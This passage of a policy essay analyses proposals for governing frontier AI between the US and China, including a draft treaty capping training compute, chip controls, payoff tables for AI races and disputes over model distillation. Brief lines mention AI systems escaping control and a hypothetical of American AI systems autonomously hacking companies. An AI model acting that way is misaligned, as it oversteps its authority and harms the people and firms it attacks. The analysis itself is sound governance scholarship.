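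Training runs below 10²² FLOP would not need permission, but those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would. To get it, the developer would have to hand over its code for review, give officials supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would then both have to be present and approve the run in writing. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week, so a Brazilian university that wanted to train a modest language model for two weeks would need the consent of two foreign governments.

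Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and they think setting the cap too high could be disastrous. That argument is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe. But the cap would also forbid the kind of models that millions of people already use without catastrophe. The technical body could grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, again subject to either power's veto.

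To check the caps, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would check how the chips were being used, and if they could not rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

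Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The treaty's limit of sixteen H100-equivalents is far below the size they are confident of detecting from outside. For smaller clusters they rely on sales records, interviews and police work by the country concerned, which offer little assurance if that country's government is hiding the clusters.

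New chips should be easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips used in AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Under the treaty, monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and the Council could limit annual production to prevent stockpiling. Taiwan would be covered by a copy of its existing arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, under which it accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This deals with the legal difficulty, but most of the world's advanced AI chips would still come from an island claimed by China, one of the two Council members.

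Controls on chips would weaken if training methods kept improving. Researchers have been cutting the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three a year. After four years at that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody checks training runs. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that would make general-purpose training much more effective or let developers spread training over small hidden clusters, as well as the design of better AI chips. Some of this research would be illegal, and the rest would be supervised. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member state and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

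The research ban looks like the weakest part of the design. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to watch, but they acknowledge that a new approach might need only a few people and ordinary computers. They cite as a precedent the American law that makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law is constitutional. Few people knew the subject when the law took effect, whereas nearly five million have taken one popular online course in machine learning.

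The draft has no article on how new members join, even though it needs nearly every state to join. Scher and colleagues think that a pact between the United States and China alone would hold only until the next developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They rely mostly on incentives to bring in other states. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but they would need both Council members' approval to buy chipmaking equipment. Outsiders could normally buy neither, but they could still rent monitored chips over the internet. If a state still refused to join, the coalition could impose sanctions. A state that signs to escape sanctions may not have given the recognition that Simpson's definition requires.

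If one member accuses another of cheating, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then order an inspection, and the accused must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The coalition does not have to prove intent, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

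This procedure could work against a middle-sized state but not against either of the two Council members, since each would have to agree to its own inspection. The states running the regime would thus be partly exempt from it. Scher and colleagues partly anticipate this. They would have both powers run their own intelligence operations alongside the common inspections, and they would offer asylum to whistleblowers. They would also let any member take protective action on credible evidence without waiting for the Council, which would review the action afterwards. If that review also needs consensus, as the draft seems to require, China could strike an American data centre and then block any finding against itself. The treaty therefore offers a verified limit on every state, but joint enforcement only against states other than the two powers.

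A member could leave on twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it resumed forbidden work. North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why such terms are attractive, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing complying with them. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they left out, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's clusters.

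### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from national law and adds international institutions one by one. He also has a different aim, which is for governments to be sure that companies develop frontier AI safely, and he expects the companies to keep developing it.

His first institution is domestic regulation. A company planning a very large training run (at that time, above 10²⁶ FLOP) would tell its government in advance. Later it would have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need permission, as it would for a rocket launch. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and regulators could hold back a model that failed independent tests. The government would not let a company that refused to take part accumulate the chips for such a run.

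An International AI Agency would then check that these national regimes met a common standard. Like the IAEA, it would both share the benefits of the technology and guard against its misuse. Belfield hoped it would grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, whose members were the United States and ten partners, including Britain, Japan and the European Union. China was not a member, though it had committed to founding its own institute.

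A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some force by allowing only countries whose regulation it had certified to import the most advanced chips. Belfield calls this a non-proliferation treaty for AI. He thinks suppliers could enforce it more easily than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while the nuclear-related goods that exporting states control have between six and 59 each.

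The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would carry out the largest training runs. It would begin as a pilot, then grow and absorb the remaining projects in those countries. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, so the United States and its allies would run his regime for most of its existence, with China outside it.

A bargain may still be possible. American export controls have denied China the best chips since 2022, so China has a reason to accept inspections if certification would get it those chips. But Washington would then be supplying its main rival with what it has worked hardest to withhold. The offer also loses value as Chinese chipmakers improve. Beijing could reasonably ask who wrote the standard and whether the agency would ever inspect American laboratories as closely as Chinese ones.

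The design depends on Belfield's expectation that the compute behind the largest models would keep growing, so that soon only a few of the world's richest companies could train one. He says that his scenarios would be much less compelling otherwise. This expectation has held up only in part. The leading American companies have spent enormous sums, but Kimi K2 Thinking's comparatively small training run suggests that a state without the best chips can still follow fairly closely behind. Belfield also described the regime's first steps as already taken, but President Trump revoked one of them, a US executive order on AI, in January 2025.

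### Non-proliferation, verified limits and monopoly

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare types of regime without drafting one. They classify regimes by who enforces the rules and by whether the rules cover developing, spreading or using a technology. They argue that rules made by professions or single governments will not be enough when breaking them brings large military or economic rewards. That leaves four arrangements that might govern what states do with AI in their armed forces.

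The most familiar regime combines non-proliferation with norms of use. States that have the technology keep it from spreading and accept some limits on how they use it, but they continue to develop it. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this the only multilateral arrangement with a strong historical precedent, and they think it may be the necessary foundation for governing AI. But they doubt it would work as well as it has for nuclear weapons, because software is easy to copy and people use AI every day on ordinary devices.

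Verified limits, such as those in the draft treaty, would go further because they restrict development itself, in great powers as well as small ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspecting some AI systems could destroy their value. Shells still work after inspectors have counted them, but a cyber weapon depends on the target not knowing about it. They add that great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive as IAEA inspections, though the record is slightly better than that suggests. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed thirteen years of inspections, and monitors at the gates of former missile plants could weigh large vehicles as they left and X-ray some of them. However, those monitors had to stay outside the plant, while the AI treaty would put them inside the data centre.

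Under an international monopoly, a single organisation would control the most advanced AI and nobody would be allowed to compete with it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this might need less intrusive monitoring, because a rival that started in secret would be too far behind to catch up quickly. In 1946 the United States proposed something similar for atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was working. An AI monopoly would face another difficulty, because only a long lead would protect it from rivals. With a lead of six to ten months, it would need to monitor them about as closely as any other regime would.

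The remaining arrangement is hegemony by default, in which one state or company gets so far ahead that it can dictate terms. This would fail Simpson's test for legalised hegemony. The Chinese government might see Belfield's joint project in much the same way, whatever its founders intended.

The designs differ most in what they ask of the great powers themselves. Several entries below are inferences from how a design would work.

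| Design | Who holds special rights | Who is bound | What the excluded receive | Level of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | United States and China | All members, including those two | Monitored chips and continued use of existing models | Verified limit; joint enforcement against third states |
| Domestic rules | Nobody | Each country's own companies | Nothing | None, or a shared norm |
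| International AI Agency | Probably the states that write its standards | All members | A share of research and benefits | Verification of national rules |
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that make and export advanced chips | Importing states | Chips, once certified | Verified limit for importers; joint enforcement among suppliers |
| US-led partnership | United States and its allies | Companies in those countries | A promised share of benefits | None with China until the last stage |
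| Non-proliferation with norms | States already at the frontier | Mostly everyone else | Civilian uses, on the nuclear model | Shared norm among leaders; verified limit for others |
| Verified limits | Perhaps nobody, or whoever runs the inspections | Great and small powers alike | Assurance that rivals have stopped too | Verified limit |
| International monopoly | Whoever controls the organisation | Everyone outside it | Whatever the organisation shares | Joint enforcement |

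A state's preference between these may depend on how confident it is of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state unsure of its place in a race will favour limits on the race as insurance, while a state that expects to win will prefer rules about who may enter. American policy fits the latter, since Washington has restricted China's access to chips far more readily than it has restricted its own companies. The draft treaty would require the United States to switch to limits on the race while it is still ahead.

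### Whether great powers give up weapons they cannot replace

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology unless they had another ready way to do the same job. If they are right, this counts heavily against the draft treaty.

Scher and colleagues cite many arms agreements as precedents, but most of them restricted weapons for which states had substitutes. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only those launched from land, so both sides could still fire similar missiles from ships and aircraft. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 stopped underground tests above 150 kilotons, but smaller warheads on more accurate missiles could destroy most of the same targets. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. That is an encouraging precedent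 for stopping a technology early, but soldiers had many other ways to disable an enemy, and nobody thought blinding lasers would decide a war.

Biological weapons could be very destructive, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned even their development. The United States had already given them up in 1969, when it had a large nuclear arsenal to rely on. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. This case supports the claim, but it also shows the risk of limits that nobody verifies.

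The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a harder precedent to dismiss. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size and number of their battleships, which most of them regarded as their most important naval weapon. They scrapped dozens of ships. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers or submarines, so the powers built more of both as substitutes. Aircraft carriers later replaced the battleship altogether, but few admirals expected that in 1922, so the five governments accepted the limits without knowing what would take its place. The arrangement lasted until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

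The best counterexample is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, and agreed not to develop defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Nothing else could shoot down an incoming nuclear missile, so in the narrow sense the technology had no substitute. A defender of the claim can reply, correctly, that each side could still protect itself by threatening to retaliate, and that the defences of the time would not have stopped a large attack anyway. But if the threat of retaliation counts as a substitute for missile defence, then almost any weapon has some substitute, and it is hard to say what would refute the claim.

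The great powers have capped and reduced their nuclear arsenals without giving them up. This is consistent with the claim that states don't give up technologies that are militarily decisive and impossible to replace, but it is thin evidence for a general rule. Very few technologies have met both conditions, and nuclear weapons may be the only clear case.

AI would fit the pattern of past arms control better at the lower end of its abilities. Under the draft treaty, states could keep their existing models and build narrow systems for particular tasks, and these might be good enough for many military purposes. But if superintelligence does what its advocates expect, no substitute would come close to matching it, and a government that believed it could control such a system would have every reason to refuse a ban. Scher and colleagues answer that no government could control it with present methods,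 so a state that gave it up would be removing a danger to itself and would need no substitute. American and Soviet leaders accepted limits on missile defence after somewhat similar reasoning, because many of them had concluded that large defences would only provoke the other side into building more missiles. The prospects for a cap on AI training may depend less on the historical record than on whether leaders in both capitals come to see superintelligence as a hazard to whoever builds it. Even then, they would have to accept a cap far below the level of superintelligence and give up many systems that they could probably control.

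## The objection that the powers' interests diverge

Two governments can fear the same disaster and still want different things from a rule to prevent it. A cap on AI training might make the United States and China equally safe, but it would also affect which ended up ahead. Realists hold that states must protect themselves because no higher authority will. They expect rivals to care so much about who ends up ahead that they often fail to make themselves safer, even when neither government is foolish or malicious.

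### Relative gains and the security dilemma

Most arguments for cooperation rest on each side's absolute gains. Realists pay more attention to relative gains, or what a state gains compared with its rival. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that when a deal would benefit two states, each will ask which benefits more, because the other could use a larger share to harm it later. Suppose an agreement on AI safety were worth $10 billion to the United States and $30 billion to China. Both would gain, but officials in Washington would want to know what China could do with the extra $20 billion.

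Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that this worry is strongest when only two states matter. When there are more, a state that does slightly worse than one partner may do better than several others. Robert Powell argued in the same year that the worry depends on whether states could profitably use force against each other, since otherwise a rival's larger share does little harm. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI, because two states lead and both want it for their armed forces.

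The security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950, makes things worse. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of the reason and arms as well, and both end up less safe. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attackers have an advantage over defenders and nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. A fortress is fairly reassuring because it cannot be used to invade. An AI model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's power grid, and the training run looks the same from outside whichever use is intended.

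Some governments may also expect a large reward for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this reasoning before criticising it, and defines AGI as AI agents at least as good as the most competent humans at all cognitive work. A government that wants to race usually believes that developers can build AGI soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that its own security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or soon will. A few months' lead matters little in most technologies, but it could matter a great deal here if AI systems took over AI research, because the leader might then improve its systems faster and faster while its rival was still catching up.

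A government with these beliefs would avoid regulating its own developers and would try to slow down its rival's. Much American policy in 2025 and 2026 fits this description.

### Why both the leader and the follower resist limits

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) conclude that binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI is "close to impossible" under present conditions. They accept that governments can agree on narrow matters. On anything larger, they think the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement, because it could regulate them at home. They also think China cannot accept inspections that would reveal its models' weights and training methods to outsiders.

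The claim about the United States seems too strong. A domestic law would slow only American companies, and the usual complaint about such laws is that China would catch up. An agreement that also bound China would address that complaint, so it offers Washington something that domestic regulation cannot. The claim about China is harder to dispute. American companies also guard their weights, and would presumably object to Chinese inspectors just as much.

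Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at the US National Security Council under President Biden. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before a summit in Beijing, he argued that the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists using a dangerous model. He put China eight months behind and thinks its leaders expect to close the gap, so they would reject any meaningful limit on their ability to do so.

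McGuire's main evidence is the two governments' official dialogue on AI in 2024. He says the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American chip controls. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and who think concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

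This is one American official's account of one meeting, and the Chinese diplomats' complaints about chips have more than one explanation. The diplomats might have wanted chips and had no interest in safety, or they might have cared about safety but thought it unreasonable to discuss it with a government that was trying to hold their country back. McGuire himself says that Beijing had long sought such a dialogue. He was too pessimistic on at least one point. He thought nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability for which the two powers would give up the advantages of AI, but in November 2026 they agreed that humans should be involved in every major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

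In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire told Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, that summer that while China is close behind, the United States will find it very hard politically, and perhaps unwise, to adopt rules that let China narrow the gap. He said China, meanwhile, will think it can catch up and will cut corners on safety to do so. He worried that a future U.S. president might have to choose between stopping American AI systems from autonomously hacking companies and keeping the American lead. On this view, both governments resist limits because the gap is small.

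Even if the United States and China agreed to a joint cap, their interests would still conflict over where to set it. If negotiators set it at the level of today's best American models, Chinese developers could keep working until they reached it, probably within a year, and the American lead would be gone. If they set it at the level of today's best Chinese models and let everyone keep what they had already built, the United States would hold its lead for as long as the treaty lasted. Either cap would reduce the danger, but China would prefer the first and the United States the second.

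### How beliefs about danger change the choice

A hypothetical example shows how much governments' beliefs about the danger can affect their choices. Two powers each decide whether to race or hold back. Leading alone is worth 10 to a power, parity 5 and falling behind 0. If a disaster happens, both powers lose 100, whoever caused it. A disaster is possible only if at least one power races. The expected value of an outcome for each power is the value of its position minus 100 times the chance of disaster.

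When the danger is small, the chance of disaster might be 2 per cent if one power races and 4 per cent if both do. If its rival holds back, a power can expect 10 − 2 = 8 from racing and 5 from holding back. If its rival races, it can expect 5 − 4 = 1 from racing and 0 − 2 = −2 from holding back. Racing is better in either case, so both powers race and each gets 1, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who favour racing think the powers are in it.

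If the chances rise to 8 per cent with one racer and 12 per cent with two, each power does best by doing what the other does. When its rival holds back, a power gets 10 − 8 = 2 from racing, which is less than the 5 it gets from holding back. When its rival races, racing gives 5 − 12 = −7 and holding back gives 0 − 8 = −8, so racing is slightly better. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if each of them stays at his post. The powers need some trust, but not much, because with these numbers a power does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in four.

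Finally, the danger from one racer could stay at 8 per cent while a second racer raises it to 16 per cent. If its rival races, a power would then get 5 − 16 = −11 by racing and still get −8 by holding back. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, so even a power that expects its rival to cheat does better by holding back.

| Chance of disaster with one racer, then two | Rival holds back: value of racing, then of holding back | Rival races: value of racing, then of holding back | Better choice |
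|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4% | 8, 5 | 1, −2 | Race in either case |
| 8%, 12% | 2, 5 | −7, −8 | Do what the rival does |
| 8%, 16% | 2, 5 | −11, −8 | Hold back in either case |

The prizes are the same in all three cases, so beliefs about danger determine which game the powers are playing. With these prizes, a power gains by racing against a rival that holds back only if a single racer brings less than a 5 per cent chance of disaster. It gains by racing against another racer only if the second racer adds less than five percentage points to that chance. In a fourth possible case, the chance of disaster is 4 per cent with one racer and 10 per cent with two. Each power would then race if the other held back and hold back if the other raced, so each would have a reason to commit early to racing, in the hope that its rival would hold back.

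The powers may also disagree about the danger. If Washington holds the view in the first row and Beijing the view in the second, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing will race because it expects Washington to. One optimistic government is enough to start a race unless the other holds something like the view in the third row, so persuading only the more cautious one would achieve very little.

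Concern for relative gains adds a further difficulty. A disaster that harms both powers equally does not change the gap between them. A government that cared only about the gap would therefore race however great the danger, since racing puts it 10 points ahead of a rival that holds back and level with one that races. Probably no government cares only about the gap. But in the second and third rows, racing becomes better in every case once a government values a one-point lead over its rival at more than 0.3 points of its own payoff. Realists can fairly reply to the example that fear of disaster must outweigh rivalry as well as the ordinary rewards of winning.

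### Chip controls and copied models

American chip policy is the clearest example of a power acting as the objection describes. The United States has kept China from buying the best AI chips since 2022. In October 2023 it extended the ban to chips sent to a third country for a company headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that the rule left unclear whether renting counted. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips could apparently rent time on them in foreign data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers.

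In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to stop this with a rule. Its aim was to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Under the rule's main test, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

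The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for qualifying customers headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen at which Trump and Xi reached their agreement on human involvement.

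American policy has been less consistent than a realist might expect from a state guarding its lead. The bureau previously advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, but it now maintains that they have covered such services for China since 2023. The bureau also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. Washington still lets China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under licence, which a government concerned only with relative gains would probably not allow. American chip companies want the revenue, and some officials evidently give that weight.

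China has not ordered many H200s. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips and supporting technology, which he thought was probably many years behind. He was defending his government's policy, so his estimate needs some caution, but McGuire also thinks China is far from independent. McGuire estimated that China would make only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms, and he told Froman that Chinese developers were becoming more reliant on American technology. The Chinese government may well want to replace American chips, but it has had limited success so far.

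The other dispute is over distillation, in which developers use the answers of a strong "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, with government encouragement. In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train an Alibaba model. Distillation helps developers who are short of chips because they can reuse answers that took the teacher a lot of computation to produce.

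The September 2026 advisory from US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation, and Anthropic separately blamed seven Chinese laboratories for campaigns against Claude. McGuire said that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This is weak evidence of distillation, since a model can pick up such phrases from text posted online. McGuire added that, according to the White House, Moonshot had trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither set of disclosures measures how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on distillation.

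China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry is right that the technique is common. McGuire says that American laboratories distil their own large models into smaller ones, but not one another's, because their terms of service forbid it. According to an American official quoted by Reuters, Chinese regulators said privately that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitment.

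Zhou (2026) writes in the newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese company on its main trade blacklist over distillation. The US and Chinese governments have kept talking while accusing each other.

The two disputes worsen each other, much as the security dilemma predicts. American officials describe chip controls as protection against a military rival, and Chinese officials describe them as an attempt to hold China down. The controls give Chinese developers more reason to rent chips abroad, distil American models and support a domestic chip industry. Washington treats each of these as a reason for tighter controls, so each government can sincerely believe it is responding to the other.

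The powers might also behave this way in a stag hunt in which neither trusts the other, so the pattern doesn't prove that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters because better assurances could change what they do in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still race even if it were certain the other would hold back.

### Whether winning would be worth it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish state that expects to win. They first question how much the winner would gain. Very advanced AI might let a state dominate a rival that had only today's systems, but not necessarily a rival one step behind, so the state might need to be many steps ahead. They cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, military strength depends largely on having many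 weapons, and a state with better software would still need time to build drones.

A large lead would also be hard to keep. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level means withstanding attacks by the best-resourced states, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025. A rival could therefore steal a model's weights, learn from its answers through distillation, or sabotage the data centre. A state about to fall permanently behind would have strong reasons to try all three. If the American accusations in the disputes of 2026 are even partly true, Chinese companies have already used a leading model to reduce the value of the lead.

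Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including these three: systems could escape control, a small group could use obedient systems to seize power, or one state could start a war to stop another from getting AGI first. Technical work to make AI do what its developers intend would directly address only the first. Preventing the others would take laws, treaties and institutional changes, all of which are slow.

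Nuclear deterrence is their most concrete example. It depends on each side knowing that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI made it much easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and put its forces on higher alert. It would then have less time to decide whether a warning was real. Even a false belief that the other side could find its missiles might have this effect.

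Racing also weakens safety research. If developers move twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests are meant to show when a system has become too dangerous to release or develop further, but they are of little use if competition keeps a company from stopping.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put these arguments into a series of payoff tables. They say only the ranking of the outcomes matters. At first, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a shared race 2 and being left behind 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of a shared race to 1 because of the added dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because of doubts about the prize. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks and might make war less likely, and this change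 makes the game a stag hunt.

The result depends on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint. Without it, racing is as good as holding back when the rival holds back and better when the rival races. A realist could object that this step assumes the successful cooperation that is in dispute. But a simpler change gives the same result. A power racing alone could also lose control of its system, so the dangers should lower the value of racing alone as well as the value of a shared race. If racing alone falls below 3, mutual restraint is better even without any added benefit from cooperation.

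Neither route makes holding back the better choice against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they consider it unrealistic. They think racing makes a rival more likely to race, and that a state that holds back can still use agreements or threats to restrain its rival. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make the related argument that the beliefs that lead a state to race should also lead it to expect war or loss of control.

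In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought no race to AGI had yet begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had open weights. Part of this has since changed. Moonshot still published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, but Froman observed that summer that the leading American companies were not releasing their most advanced models publicly. Other specialists dislike the idea of a race. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, said that it "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic", and his fellow guest David Edelman agreed. They may be right that the two countries compete over many things besides AGI, but chip controls aimed at preserving a lead are hard to explain without some kind of race.

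The reply is persuasive about what the powers should want if the danger is large, but it is less useful for predicting what they will do, which depends on what their leaders believe. According to McGuire, the director of the CIA compared AI to "digital nuclear weapons" in June 2026. Seeing AI that way can make a government more willing to accept limits or more determined to develop powerful AI first.

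### A longer lead, or terms ready for a crisis

Those who accept the objection disagree about what to do next. McGuire wants the United States to widen its lead before it seeks any serious agreement. He would limit talks with China to AI safety, refuse to discuss export controls, and close the loopholes in those controls. He thinks this could lengthen the lead from eight months to 18 or 24. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to want it limited, even if China had to accept stricter limits on its own AI, and would comply because it feared being caught. He also told Froman that a longer lead would give the United States time to write good safety rules of its own.

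Segal also wants to preserve the lead, but he puts more weight on the government's relations with American companies. He recommends regulation that supports innovation and warns that heavy-handed or politicised treatment of the companies could slow them down and make foreign partners distrust American technology.

McGuire's plan could backfire, as the security dilemma would predict. If China fell further behind, it might ask for terms, but it might also steal more, spend more or prepare to sabotage American data centres. A state confident of winning also has less reason to accept limits, as Emery-Xu and colleagues argue, so a United States two years ahead might no longer want the agreement that its lead was supposed to produce.

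The nuclear record gives McGuire only limited support. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union refused an American plan for international control and built its own bomb. The Soviet Union was still well behind in warheads in 1963 when it agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but McGuire himself credits those agreements to the Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when they were much closer to parity.

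Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is the more likely way out of the deadlock, though they do not want one and warn that crises have often led to bad rules. A sudden, visible failure can make leaders see inaction as worse than agreement and briefly weaken the people who would normally block a deal. Chernobyl led to international conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international standards for banks. The response to COVID-19 was much less coordinated, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat as a warning about poor preparation.

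They therefore advise governments to draft treaty texts in advance, with agreed descriptions of unacceptable AI risks, so that negotiators have a draft ready when an agreement becomes possible. Government AI institutes would get legal powers to act in an emergency, under conditions set beforehand. Developers and officials would prepare technical ways to shut down a model quickly, and the powers would set up private channels between officials and between experts. Most of these steps are a small burden compared with a cap on training, and neither power would have to give up any capability before the crisis.

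The precedents support some kinds of agreement better than others. The two conventions governments adopted five months after Chernobyl dealt with reporting accidents and helping the countries affected, but did not limit anyone's reactors. The banking standards made banks hold more capital, but no great power had to give up a military advantage. The test ban that followed the Cuban missile crisis did restrict the two main rivals, although both could continue testing underground. A comparable AI crisis might therefore produce a reporting system quite quickly and, with more difficulty, a modest limit.

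An accident might also make the rivalry worse. Beijing might mistake an American accident for an attack, for example, and speed up its own programme. Wilkinson and colleagues warn about such misattribution and recommend private channels. These would be most useful in the first few hours, when neither government knew what had happened.

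## The objection that the powers hold rival views of international order

If the United States and China both wanted to cap training at 10²⁶ FLOP, and each expected to give up as much as the other, their interests would no longer conflict. They would still have to decide whether the cap applied to France and Brazil, who would judge complaints, and whether inspectors could test a model's answers to political questions. Governments answer such questions based on their ideas about who may rule, by what right, and over what. If those ideas conflict, better terms may not help, because each side is objecting to the other's authority.

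Henry Kissinger made this argument about the Concert of Europe in *A World Restored* (1957). He thought an order was stable if all the great powers considered it legitimate, by which he meant only that they agreed on which arrangements were workable and which aims and methods of foreign policy were permissible. Concessions cannot satisfy a power that rejects the whole framework. Ian Clark's *Legitimacy in International Society* (2005) similarly treats legitimacy as agreement on who belongs to international society and how its members may behave.

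Neither account requires powers to have the same political system. Britain and Austria worked together in the Concert until they disagreed at Troppau about whether it could put down revolutions, a dispute about what the powers had a right to govern.

Great powers can set up a hotline with little agreement about international order, since each government only has to think it useful to be able to call the other. A directorate requires much more agreement because it gives orders to other states. Its members have to accept one another as rough equals and justify their special rights in terms other governments might accept.

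### American leadership

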